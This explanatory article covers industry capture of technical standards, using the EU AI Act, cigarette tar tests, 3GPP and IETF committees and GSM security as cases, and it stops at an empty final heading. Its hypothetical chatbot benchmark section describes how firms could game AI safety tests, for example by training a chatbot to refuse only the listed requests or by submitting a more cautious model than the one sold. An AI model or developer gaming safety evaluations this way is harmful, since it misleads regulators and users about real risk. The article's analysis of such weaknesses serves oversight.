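# Industry capture of technical standards and AI safety benchmarks

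## How a test method gets into a standard, and a standard into law

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or test methods. Private standards bodies publish most of them, and committees write the text. Firms whose products must later pass the tests usually sit on those committees, partly because they know the products best. An industry can capture a standard by steering it away from the public interest and towards its own. A standard can also freeze, which means that a test keeps its legal or market force after the threats or conditions it was written for have changed, whether or not anyone steered it.

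Laws on telecoms, cars and medical devices have left technical detail to standards for decades. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, now extends this practice to AI by leaving much of its technical detail to standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

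### Who writes a standard, and what consensus means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies, defines a standard in *Consumers and Standards* as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) sorts standards by purpose into five kinds: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Test methods belong mainly to measurement and product testing. Fort found that AI standards committees had worked first on vocabulary and then on management, and had done much less on testing.

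ISO classes the experts on its committees into seven groups: industry and commerce, government, consumers, labour, academic and research bodies, organisations that apply standards (such as testing laboratories), and non-governmental organisations. These experts take part through national delegations. Each country has an equal vote in ISO and in its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). But a delegation can draw most of its members from one group, so equal votes between countries do not guarantee balance between the groups.

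ISO defines consensus as general agreement marked by the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after an effort to hear all views and reconcile them. It does not require unanimity. The committee's chair generally decides whether the committee has reached consensus, in consultation with its secretary and the project leader, so much depends on which objections the chair considers substantial and which interests the chair considers important. It also depends on how long opponents can keep objecting. ISO says an international standard takes about three years to develop on average, and a consumer group that runs out of travel money in the second year may be unable to sustain its opposition.

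A text must also pass formal votes. Under the current rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* of ISO/IEC (2026), it goes through proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry and approval stages before publication, and decisions can be appealed. An older joint guide from ISO/IEC (1994) required approval by 75 per cent of the national bodies voting for a text to be published.

A published standard is voluntary, but firms follow it for commercial reasons. A bank card has to work in other companies' machines, and buyers write standards into their contracts. World Trade Organization rules also press governments to base national regulations on international standards where they can, so a firm that follows an international standard can sell abroad more easily. Legislators can make a standard compulsory by referring to it in law, as Malaysia has done for 31 categories of household appliance.

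### Test methods and the threats they assume

A test method is the part of a standard that specifies how to measure a product and what counts as a pass. For example, in the European standard for aggregates (the crushed stone that builders lay under floors and roads), a laboratory measures the total sulphur in the stone by a set procedure, and the producer declares the result against a table of maximum values. The procedure is in a second standard that the first one refers to.

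An AI evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, including exercises in which experts attack the system and trials with ordinary users. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Benchmarks resemble the sulphur test in that two laboratories that put the same questions to the same system should get roughly the same score. Expert attacks are less repeatable, because two teams will try different things and may reach different verdicts.

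Every safety test also has a threat model, meaning its assumptions about who or what causes harm, to whom, how, and with what means and access. Often nobody writes these down. In a hypothetical benchmark, a laboratory sends a chatbot 200 requests for instructions on making a poison, each once, in plain English, through the public chat window. The chatbot passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of them.

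| Element | What the test assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with bad intentions and no special skill, who gives up after a refusal | Trained or patient attackers, organised groups, and a system that causes harm with no human attacker |
| Means | A single open request in English | Disguised requests, long conversations, other languages, a second AI model that writes the requests |
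| Access | The public chat window, with the provider's safeguards running | A copy of the model that the attacker can retrain, or a model connected to outside tools |
| Victim | Somebody the attacker wants to poison | The user, who may be at risk of self-harm |
| Harm | Poisoning with the help of written instructions | Help gathered piecemeal from innocent-looking questions, and harm of any other kind |

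The pass mark also depends on the threat model. A chatbot that fails one time in twenty may look tolerable if each attacker tries once. But if an attacker can rephrase and try again, and each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts against the same chatbot is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

In the sulphur test's threat model, a mineral in the stone damages the building and so harms its owner. There is no attacker, and minerals do not adapt to the test. This is one reason to expect such a test to become outdated more slowly than the chatbot benchmark.

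### The European route from law to standard and back

Since 1985 the EU has generally confined its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their data in ways appropriate to the system's purpose, and to look for and reduce certain biases. Standards bodies must supply much of the detail on how to assess and reduce bias.

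The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks one or more of three recognised private organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard in support of a particular law. The result is called a harmonised standard. The Commission describes the whole procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. About 20 per cent of CEN and CENELEC's 19,000 standards are harmonised, by their own count, which Hennessy and Mügge cite in *European standardization in flux*. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The first covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

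A request for a standard can shape the tests before anyone drafts them. In its 1998 mandate for aggregates, the Commission told the committee to refer, in general, to only one method for determining each characteristic of a product. Using one method makes results comparable and trade simpler, but it leaves little room for a second method that might catch what the first one misses. In its 2023 AI request, the Commission called for standards that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which in a fast-moving field can mean methods that are already a little old.

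The private body then drafts the standard. For AI, this is done by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. The committee can write its own text or adopt an international one from ISO and IEC, with or without changes. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote, explain what the law means and comment on drafts. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission describes standardisation as "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It considers that it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the procedure is sound and the text fits the law. In practice, then, the committee largely decides which threat model to use.

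Once the draft is final, the Commission assesses it against the law and the request. This step has some force, as the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, unsuitable for the AI Act because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. A review of all the AI drafts in February 2025 also found problems with their scope and level of detail. The assessors use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It requires wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance objectively. A benchmark meets those conditions more easily than an open-ended attack by experts does. None of the criteria the Commission describes expressly covers whether the threat a test assumes is still the likely one, though an assessor could perhaps raise the point under the requirement that tests be "appropriate".

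If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. The standard has no legal effect under the law in question until it is cited. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may still prove compliance another way, but it has to build the case itself, and few firms will want to do that when they can follow the standard instead. Parliament and the member states can object to a cited standard, and the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

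The first citation for high-risk AI came in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026 on 19 October. This quality-management standard covers how a firm runs its internal processes.

The first AI request came about three years and five months before that citation. The aggregates standard took longer, from a mandate in July 1998 to citation in March 2003. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would cut the average development time from six years to four and clarify when common specifications may serve as a fallback. The proposal would repeal the 2012 regulation that now governs the system (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), but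 it still has to pass Parliament and the Council.

### How cited standards became part of EU law

For years the legal standing of these documents was unclear, because private bodies wrote them and compliance was voluntary. The question came to court in a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin, which James Elliott Construction had built on stone from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur, had caused the damage, and that the stone did not meet the Irish version of the European aggregates standard, in particular on sulphur content. Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court whether that court could interpret such a standard.

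In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference, because the standard determines whether a product is legally presumed to comply. The court reasoned that private authorship did not change this, since the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work. It also held that the standard was part of EU law even though there were other ways to prove compliance.

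The judgment means that a national regulator who thinks a test is outdated or too weak cannot simply add a better one. Under the construction directive, member states may not impose additional requirements on products that meet the standard before those products reach the market, and the Court had already ruled against Germany in 2014 for imposing them. But the Court also held that the standard's test method does not bind a national court in a contract dispute, either on how to test the product or on when. A buyer whose floor has cracked can therefore bring evidence from a different test, carried out years after delivery, and a supplier whose product passed the standard's test for market entry can still lose in court.

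If a standard is law, people should be able to read it without paying, but standards bodies get part of their income from selling standards. The Commission refused two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, access to harmonised standards on toy safety, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, according to Agence Europe's *European harmonised technical standards on toy safety must be accessible to public*. Lawyers have disagreed about how far the duty to disclose goes. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) calls the ruling's reach "somewhat ambiguous" but argues that it obliges the EU to publish such standards without waiting for a request.

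The Commission reads the ruling more narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepts a duty to disclose cited standards but says the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, because they have no legal effect. On that reading, a citizen can look up the sulphur limit but cannot find out who argued for it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that the dispute over the drafting stage is still open.

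### The American contrast

The United States has no general counterpart to the Commission's request and citation. Private bodies decide for themselves what to standardise, often with agency staff on their committees, and an agency then chooses from the existing standards. It may make compliance with a standard compulsory by incorporating it by reference into a regulation. It may instead recognise the standard as one acceptable way to show that a product meets a legal requirement, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. This second approach is closer to the European presumption.

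The way a law refers to a standard affects how easily an outdated test can be replaced. A law can name a dated edition, name a standard without a date, or point to an official list that someone keeps up to date. American incorporation by reference fixes a particular edition, so a newer one has no force in the regulation until the agency amends its rule, even if the committee replaced the test long ago. In the European system, the Commission can replace an entry on a list without reopening the law, but the old test keeps its presumption of conformity until the Commission does so.

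## What counts as capture, and what is ordinary influence

A seat on a standards committee does not by itself mean a firm has captured it, even when the firm has a financial stake in the result. Economists and political scientists define capture more narrowly, though their definitions differ. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main definitions before applying them to American AI policy.

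Wei and colleagues trace the idea of capture to the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described established firms that support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep new competitors out. On this model, capture produces too much regulation. Later work, including Daniel Carpenter's in 2013, also covers the opposite case, in which firms obtain weak rules or none. Definitions still vary, but they share the requirement that industry influences policy, according to Wei and colleagues, who cite Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review.

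Their own definition has two elements. A policy outcome goes against the public interest, and it results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers. They also say that capture puts private interests above public ones. For standards this is worth stating as a separate condition, because a committee can write a bad test that helps nobody. That gives a three-part test for capture:

1. The standard departs from the public interest.
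2. The departure serves the industry, or the part of it that sought the departure.
3. The industry's own action caused the departure.

Influence counts as capture only if all three conditions hold. If a committee writes a weak standard by mistake, that is a policy failure rather than capture, even if firms profit from it. It is also not capture when firms lobby hard for a sound standard and get it.

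### Why each condition is hard to prove

People disagree about what the public interest is. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews which goals the regulation of general-purpose AI should serve, and the answers included 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. Some of the goals can conflict, since a demanding safety test may prevent harm but also slow innovation. Someone who cares most about safety may therefore see capture in a light test that someone who cares most about innovation considers balanced.

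One way to identify capture is to judge a standard by the stated purpose of the law that relies on it. This works fairly well when the purpose is specific, such as keeping a pollutant below a limit, but badly when the law has several purposes. It fails if the industry also shaped the law.

Showing that a standard benefits an industry does little to prove capture, because most standards save firms money by making trade simpler. Firms in the same industry also want different things. A costly test may suit a large company that owns a laboratory but hurt a small one that does not.

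Causation is harder to establish. An investigator would need to know what the committee would have written without the firms' efforts, and most of the evidence is private. Wei and colleagues chose to interview experts partly for this reason. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Their answers are slightly stronger evidence because the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also warn that accusations of capture can be premature while rules are still being debated, and that companies sometimes make such accusations when it seems to suit them.

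### Expert advice, designing to the test, and fraud

A firm can also improve its results without steering the standard. The hypothetical poison benchmark from the previous section, with its 200 requests to a chatbot, illustrates the differences.

| Conduct | What the firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert participation | Gives the committee knowledge it lacks | Reports that attackers often rephrase a refused request, so the committee adds rephrased requests |
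| Capture | Steers the test towards its own interest and away from the public's | Persuades the committee to leave out rephrased requests because its chatbot fails on them |
| Designing to the test | Changes the product to score better, without a matching improvement in use | Trains the chatbot to refuse the 200 listed requests and little else |
| Fraud | Deceives the tester about the product | Submits a more cautious chatbot than the one it sells |

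Volkswagen committed fraud when it fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test. Designing a product to do well on a test doesn't require such deception and may not break any rules. But it can lead to capture later, because a firm that has built its product around a test has a reason to oppose changes to it.

### How a filter cigarette passes the smoking machine

Cigarette testing is an unusually well-documented case, because US legal settlements made many internal tobacco company papers public. In the test, a machine smokes the cigarette and a laboratory measures the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in the smoke. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives ISO's standard settings as a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, taken once a minute.

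Many cigarette filters have tiny holes. The machine leaves them open, so fresh air enters and dilutes the smoke, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them. If 80 per cent of the air in a 35-millilitre machine puff enters through the holes, only 7 millilitres pass through the burning tobacco. A smoker who covers every hole and takes the same puff draws all 35 millilitres through the tobacco, five times as much.

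Smokers may also take bigger and more frequent puffs. In 2018 ISO published a second, "intense" set of conditions, with a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds and all the holes blocked. For the same imaginary cigarette, these conditions draw 110 millilitres a minute through the tobacco instead of 7, nearly 16 times as much, although the cigarette would also burn down sooner.

Measurements on real cigarettes show a large gap too. EU law allows at most 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide per cigarette. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) puts emissions in actual use at two to three times the ISO reading on average. TabakNee belongs to a Dutch anti-smoking foundation that went to court over the test. Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) cites research by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute,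 that found intake could be more than fifteen times as high. That figure is a maximum and probably comes from heavily ventilated cigarettes. Machine tests with taped holes and harder puffing give a better idea of what smokers inhale, but they don't measure it directly.

There is dispute over how much smokers compensate for the diluted smoke. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, argues that compensation is only partial in the short term, and that people who switch to a lower-tar brand do take in less. The paper comes from a tobacco-research publisher. Even if compensation is only partial, intake falls by less than the machine reading does, so the reading exaggerates the benefit of switching.

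Tobacco companies knew that smokers could get more tar from a cigarette than the testing machine measured. In the 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay as having 1 milligram of tar. Its filter had channels that drew in extra air, and when they were blocked, the cigarette gave 5 milligrams. When its rival Philip Morris objected, British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes give people more tar than they give the machine.

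### Five channels into a standards committee

ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, dates from 1968. Much of its technical work came from CORESTA, a research organisation that industry chemists founded in 1955. The internal papers and the committee's own records show several ways an industry can influence a standard.

Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 plenary meeting, two were from the secretariat and only seven others said they represented their national standards body. The committee's chair around 2000 had worked for Imperial Tobacco and reputedly invented a type of ventilated filter. The chair has real power because they judge whether the committee has reached consensus. People have also complained about the balance of seats on JTC 21, the European AI committee.

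**Agenda.** A committee can only vote on the methods that somebody puts before it. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris researcher estimated that the committee was about 80 per cent industry, called CORESTA entirely industry-controlled, and advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. In AI policy, experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other channel, in 15 of 17 interviews. Agenda-setting includes getting others to accept a company's preferred measurements as the default.

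**Test data.** To show that a method works, several laboratories have to try it on the same products and compare results. CORESTA ran these trials. When government laboratories wanted to join the experimental work on roll-your-own tobacco, CORESTA's 1996 minutes record a proposal to invite them to help validate the method after CORESTA had settled it. By then, they could find errors in the procedure but would have had much less say in what it measured.

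The ISO committee took up the Barclay dispute at meetings in Paris in 1985, Turkey in 1986 and China in 1988. A tobacco company could treat the travel as a business expense, while a health charity would have had to take the money from other work. Cost was probably not the only obstacle to attending, since health groups had already been paying little attention to ISO.

Wei and colleagues give the example of a firm that joins a standards committee and repeatedly stalls the discussion. Delay helps whoever benefits from the existing test. The Barclay dispute lasted about four years, though it is not clear that either side stalled on purpose.

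Companies that influence a committee influence policy only if a government adopts the committee's text. Wei and colleagues classify this route as indirect capture because it runs through a private body. It appealed to Philip Morris because, according to a 1990 company document, governments often accept a "precooked" solution from a credible international organisation without changing it.

### Did the industry cause the weak test?

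The public-interest condition seems fairly easy to meet for cigarettes. The EU limits exist to protect health, but the test passes cigarettes that exceed those limits when people smoke them. The industry's defence is that the machine was only meant to compare brands under identical conditions, and Baker points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, said so in 1967. So the method may be adequate for ranking cigarettes, and the mistake may have been to use it for a health limit. But EU legislators used it partly because there was no other international standard, and the industry had a large part in deciding what that standard was.

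The test benefited the industry by letting companies keep ventilated cigarettes on the market under the limits and sell them as "light" or "mild".

Causation is the weakest part of the case. According to Baker, the FTC specified the first machine standard in 1966, and CORESTA, to which critics have traced the method, published a similar one three years later. Public health scientists had also been calling for lower-tar cigarettes since the 1950s. A government agency could therefore arrive at much the same test for reasons that seemed good at the time, so the original method does not look like capture.

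The evidence is stronger for a later revision. By 1988 Philip Morris expected Europe to limit tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette, but European Marlboros measured about 15.5. In a 1993 memo, a company executive described a strategy of harmonising the national methods of measuring tar, which took a team from 23 markets three years. The resulting ISO method lowered the reading by about 1 milligram, to about 14.5, and the executive noted that the cigarette itself had not changed.

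Baker describes the same harmonisation as ordinary technical work that followed many comparisons between laboratories. National methods had differed by about 10 per cent, so any common method would have changed the readings somewhere. The Marlboro figure fell by about 6 per cent, which is within that range. Neutral experts might have chosen the same method. The memo is good evidence of what the company wanted and how it benefited, but it doesn't establish what the committee would have done without the company. This revision still comes closer than anything else in the cigarette record to meeting all three conditions.

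### The Dutch challenge to the cigarette test

The 2014 EU tobacco directive requires laboratories to measure emissions by named ISO standards. In 2018 Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation, asked the Dutch food safety authority to use a more intense Canadian method and to remove cigarettes that failed it from sale. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam sent questions to the EU's highest court.

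The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022) summarizes the ruling in case C-160/20. The Court found that the directive was valid and that its reference to the ISO methods was mandatory. A World Health Organization treaty requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, but the Court held that it does not forbid all industry participation. The "mere fact" that tobacco companies had helped set the standards at ISO did not make the EU rule invalid. This fits the three-part test, since a seat on the committee does not by itself prove capture.

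The Court also refused to judge the directive's validity on the studies put to it, because they dated from after the directive was adopted on 3 April 2014. A rule that was defensible when it was adopted can therefore survive this kind of challenge, and so be frozen in place, even if later research shows that its test is poor.

The Court held that the ISO standards bound manufacturers, who could get them from national standards bodies, but not the general public, because the EU had not published them in its *Official Journal*. This gave the foundation its one opening, and the Rotterdam court then ruled for it. The Rotterdam court found that the ISO method did not fit the directive because it took too little account of the holes that smokers cover, and it ordered the authority to act. The tobacco manufacturers, the authority, the health ministry and the foundation all appealed.

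The appeal led to a second ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which the Court summarises in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). In April 2026 the Court held that people must have free access to standards that an EU law of this kind relies on, and that the EU must pay for this. But the foundation did have access to the official text, so it could not insist on another method. In October the Dutch appeal tribunal for trade and industry annulled the Rotterdam judgment. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that this decision is final.

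Unlike the contract dispute over Irish pyrite, the tobacco case did not allow for evidence from a different test. According to TabakNee, the food safety authority and the health ministry agree in principle that the ISO method is inadequate. TabakNee also reports that the Dutch government had told parliament it wanted to act against these cigarettes but needed a firm legal basis. Neither the authority nor the ministry could replace the test alone. The European Commission can adapt the methods to scientific progress, as the National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) points out. ISO has had a method that blocks the filter's ventilation holes since 2018, so the industry's hold on the ISO committee can no longer fully explain why the law still relies on the old method.

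### The case for letting industry draft

Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge and information about what firms are doing. A company's engineers often know how its product fails before anyone outside does. They can also tell a committee whether ordinary laboratories could run a proposed test. A committee without them may write a test that nobody can repeat or that measures the wrong thing.

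The cigarette case gives this argument some support, because keeping firms out of the drafting would not have been enough to produce a good test. The FTC is a public agency, but its machine method had the same basic weakness as the industry's. The agency later acknowledged that smokers' compensation greatly reduced the value of its ratings.

Industry drafting has served the public better in dentistry. According to *Normative Approaches for Oral Health*, manufacturers, dentists or scientists can each propose an ISO standard. Working groups are supposed to draw experts from all sides so that no single interest dominates. ISO's strict procedure is one reason firms can use the standards to show that they comply with the law. Dentists are probably a useful check, since they know the materials and have to treat the patient when a filling fails. The tobacco committee also worked under ISO procedures,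 but had few people in a comparable position.

Competition between firms can also act as a check. Philip Morris had the expertise to see that the machine was misreading Barclay, and a commercial reason to complain. Its complaint led to work on a new method for filters with channels, which a committee of outsiders might not have started for years. But the 1989 settlement required the new method to leave the readings for conventional ventilated cigarettes unchanged. Both companies sold those cigarettes, so neither had a reason to object.

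## Telecoms: control of the committee and the attacker a standard assumes

Telecoms committees are easier to study than the tobacco committee, because two of the industry's standards bodies publish who attends and who chairs their meetings. 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards bodies, writes the specifications for mobile networks, and its delegates speak for the companies that send them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Anyone may join it, and participants formally speak only for themselves.

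### Who becomes a chair

As at ISO, the chairs of working groups in both bodies judge when there is consensus and decide which technical contributions the group accepts. In 2019 Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, told senators that chairs employed by Chinese companies might steer 5G standards towards their employers' interests.

Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs because of their personal attributes or their employer. They compiled 310,685 attendance records, starting in 1994 for the IETF and 1999 for 3GPP, and identified 1,286 people who had served as chair or vice-chair. Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm had the most attendance. The figures below are for 2014 to 2017.

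| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a top-five company | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Work for a top-20 organisation | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Average number of earlier meetings attended | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |

Large companies hold far more than their share of chair positions, but chairs are also much more experienced than other attendees. To separate the effect of employer from that of experience, Baron and Kanevskaia compared each new chair with the people who had attended the previous year. At 3GPP, the advantage of working for a top company was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for experience and patents. At the IETF, employees of the top five companies still had an advantage.

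They then followed people whose employer changed because of a merger or spin-off. Such a change doesn't alter a person's ability, so any change in their chance of becoming chair probably comes from the new employer. Here too, working for a top-five company seemed to help at the IETF, though the evidence was weak (significant only at the 10 per cent level). It made no clear difference at 3GPP.

This is surprising, since 3GPP is the body where delegates openly represent companies. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that open representation may lead a body to adopt rules about balance. In 3GPP, for example, a group's chair and vice-chair normally cannot come from the same region or group of companies. This explanation is tentative because there are only two bodies to compare.

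Money may still matter, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for ten years, and the engineer then has the experience that wins elections. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that their method cannot separate ability from experience that an employer paid for. Their research centre has received money from Qualcomm, one of the five companies.

National influence is just as hard to infer from a count of posts. SESEC, which reports on Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, found that Chinese organisations held 36 per cent of 3GPP's chairs and vice-chairs in October 2021, up from 17 per cent in 2012. But Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, found that people from China held a smaller share of chairs than of seats. The two counts differ partly because SESEC classified posts by organisation, while Baron and Kanevskaia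 classified people mainly by where they lived. Huawei holds more chairs than its attendance would predict, but so do other large companies. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* concludes that any capture of the largest standards bodies is "yet to become apparent".

3GPP has since capped the number of votes one company can cast through its subsidiaries, which was previously unlimited, but the cap is still high. According to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*, a member may not vote if 16 members from the same corporate group have already voted in that ballot. The limit is eight if they all belong to 3GPP through the same regional body.

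None of these studies measures whether a chair changed the text of a standard. The clearest proof that committee officers can use a standard against a competitor comes from a court case about boilers. In 1971 a company called Hydrolevel was selling a new safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chair of the subcommittee responsible for the boiler standard at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft a question to the subcommittee about what the standard required. Its chair left the text unchanged but wrote a reply interpreting it in a way that cast doubt on devices like Hydrolevel's. The competitor's sales staff showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law.

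TruePosition, a maker of technology for locating phones, made a similar complaint about 3GPP when it sued Ericsson and others over the conduct of chairs there. The governing bodies of 3GPP and its European partner ETSI did not think the chair's decisions had broken their procedures.

### What companies do with a seat

Few members of 3GPP do any drafting. In 2000, only 62 of its 338 members supported any of the small committees that write new features into the specifications. Each committee needs at least four supporters, who share responsibility for the draft. Bar and Leiponen (2009), in *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting*, studied 62 of these committees and 44 firms in 3GPP's radio group between 2000 and 2003.

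Bar and Leiponen modelled a firm's decision to join a project as the sum of three parts: the project's direct value, the value of new indirect contacts (the partners of its partners), and the value of new direct contacts minus the effort of learning to work with them. They estimated the model by comparing each firm's actual network of contacts with the one it would have had if it had made the opposite choice. They found that contacts influenced firms' decisions, and that firms were more likely to join when their technology differed from that of the firm proposing the feature. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (2014), the published version of the study, again reports that contacts influenced which committees firms supported.

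Many firms therefore seem to join to learn and find partners, which is hard to call capture. As a result, a feature's supporters tend to be firms that complement each other. Such a committee may work well together, but it may have no competitor with a reason to point out omissions in the draft, the way Philip Morris did with the Barclay cigarette.

Patents give a smaller group of firms a more direct interest. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention, so its owner can charge every manufacturer. In 2005, ETSI's database held 837 declarations of such rights for 3G that included US patents, all from 18 firms.

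*Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) found that many companies applied for patents just before a standards meeting, then sent the inventors to argue for the technology there. The patents tended to have little technical merit. This finding comes closer to showing that committee seats change standards, because it links a company's financial interest to a proposal and to the person who presented it. It meets the second condition for capture, that the firm benefited, and partly meets the third, that the firm caused the outcome. Whether the public lost depends on what the committee would otherwise have chosen. An unnecessary patented feature adds royalties to the price of a phone but does not necessarily make the phone less safe.

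### Commercial stakes and delay

Companies can also affect a standard by slowing it down. The share of IETF participants from the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 per cent in 2001. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used this change to measure how much longer committees took as more money depended on their decisions.

A simple comparison would mislead, because commercial groups might also be working on harder problems. Simcoe's solution was to use the IETF's second type of document, which goes through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but carries no official endorsement. Companies have little reason to fight over it. His basic equation was:

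days to agreement = a × S + b × C + c × (S × C) + other factors

S is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document, and C is the private sector's share of the working group's email discussion, in percentage points. The term b measures delays that affect both types of document, such as slow reviewing. The term c measures the extra delay for standards only, which Simcoe attributes to commercial conflict.

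He estimated c at 7.8 days per percentage point. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies about 234 extra days. A typical standard took 774 days to agree. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared documents only within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days, with more uncertainty, when he allowed for authors moving disputed proposals to the unendorsed track. The delay was longest for standards close to applications, where companies were developing their own products.

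Delay can improve a standard. In Simcoe's model, technology improves while the committee argues, so a later standard may be better. The committee wastes time when a company holds out for its own design and the others have no cheap way to compensate it for giving way. Delay has another drawback for a safety or security standard. It lengthens the drafting lag, the time between the choice of a threat model and publication, and attackers can use that time to change their methods.

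### The attacker GSM left out

GSM, the digital system that carried mobile calls in Europe from 1991, had a threat model that went out of date, but no one has shown that a firm steered it. ETSI took over the specifications in 1989 and, according to *From 2G TO 3G*, gave equal status to national telecoms administrations, network operators and manufacturers. A 1986 EU decision required public telecoms buyers to use official European standards, so whatever the committee chose would have a large market.

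On the older analogue networks, anyone with a radio scanner could listen to calls, and criminals copied phones' identities to make calls at other people's expense. GSM's designers wanted to make the radio link about as secure as a fixed telephone line. They therefore planned mainly for two attackers, a person pretending to be a customer and a person listening in without transmitting.

To stop the first, GSM makes each phone prove its identity. The phone's SIM card and its home operator share a secret key. The network sends the phone a random number, the SIM combines this with the key and returns the result, and the network checks it against the one the operator expects. A criminal who overhears one exchange gains little, because the next one uses a new random number. The same calculation also produces a key that encrypts the call.

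The phone never checks that the network is genuine. A device that imitates a phone mast, known as a false base station, can get nearby phones to connect to it and can tell them not to encrypt. The designers accepted this because they assumed such equipment would be too expensive for an attacker to build or buy. The assumption was reasonable in the 1980s, when few organisations other than operators had base stations.

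The assumption did not hold for long, and within about 30 years ordinary fraudsters could carry out an attack once limited to a few governments. By the late 1990s the German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz was selling false base stations to police and intelligence services. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2010, the security researcher Chris Paget demonstrated one that cost about $1,500 to build. In 2024 police in London arrested two people over a homemade mast that had sent thousands of fraudulent text messages to nearby phones.

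GSM protected operators better than customers, because it checked the phone, which protected the operator's income, but omitted the check on the network that would have protected the customer. One would expect this from a committee on which operators were strong. But operators gained little from the omission beyond simpler equipment, and no public record shows that they argued for it in order to leave customers exposed. The third condition for capture is therefore unproven, and an honest misjudgement about cost is enough to explain the outcome.

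### Why the old assumption outlived 3G

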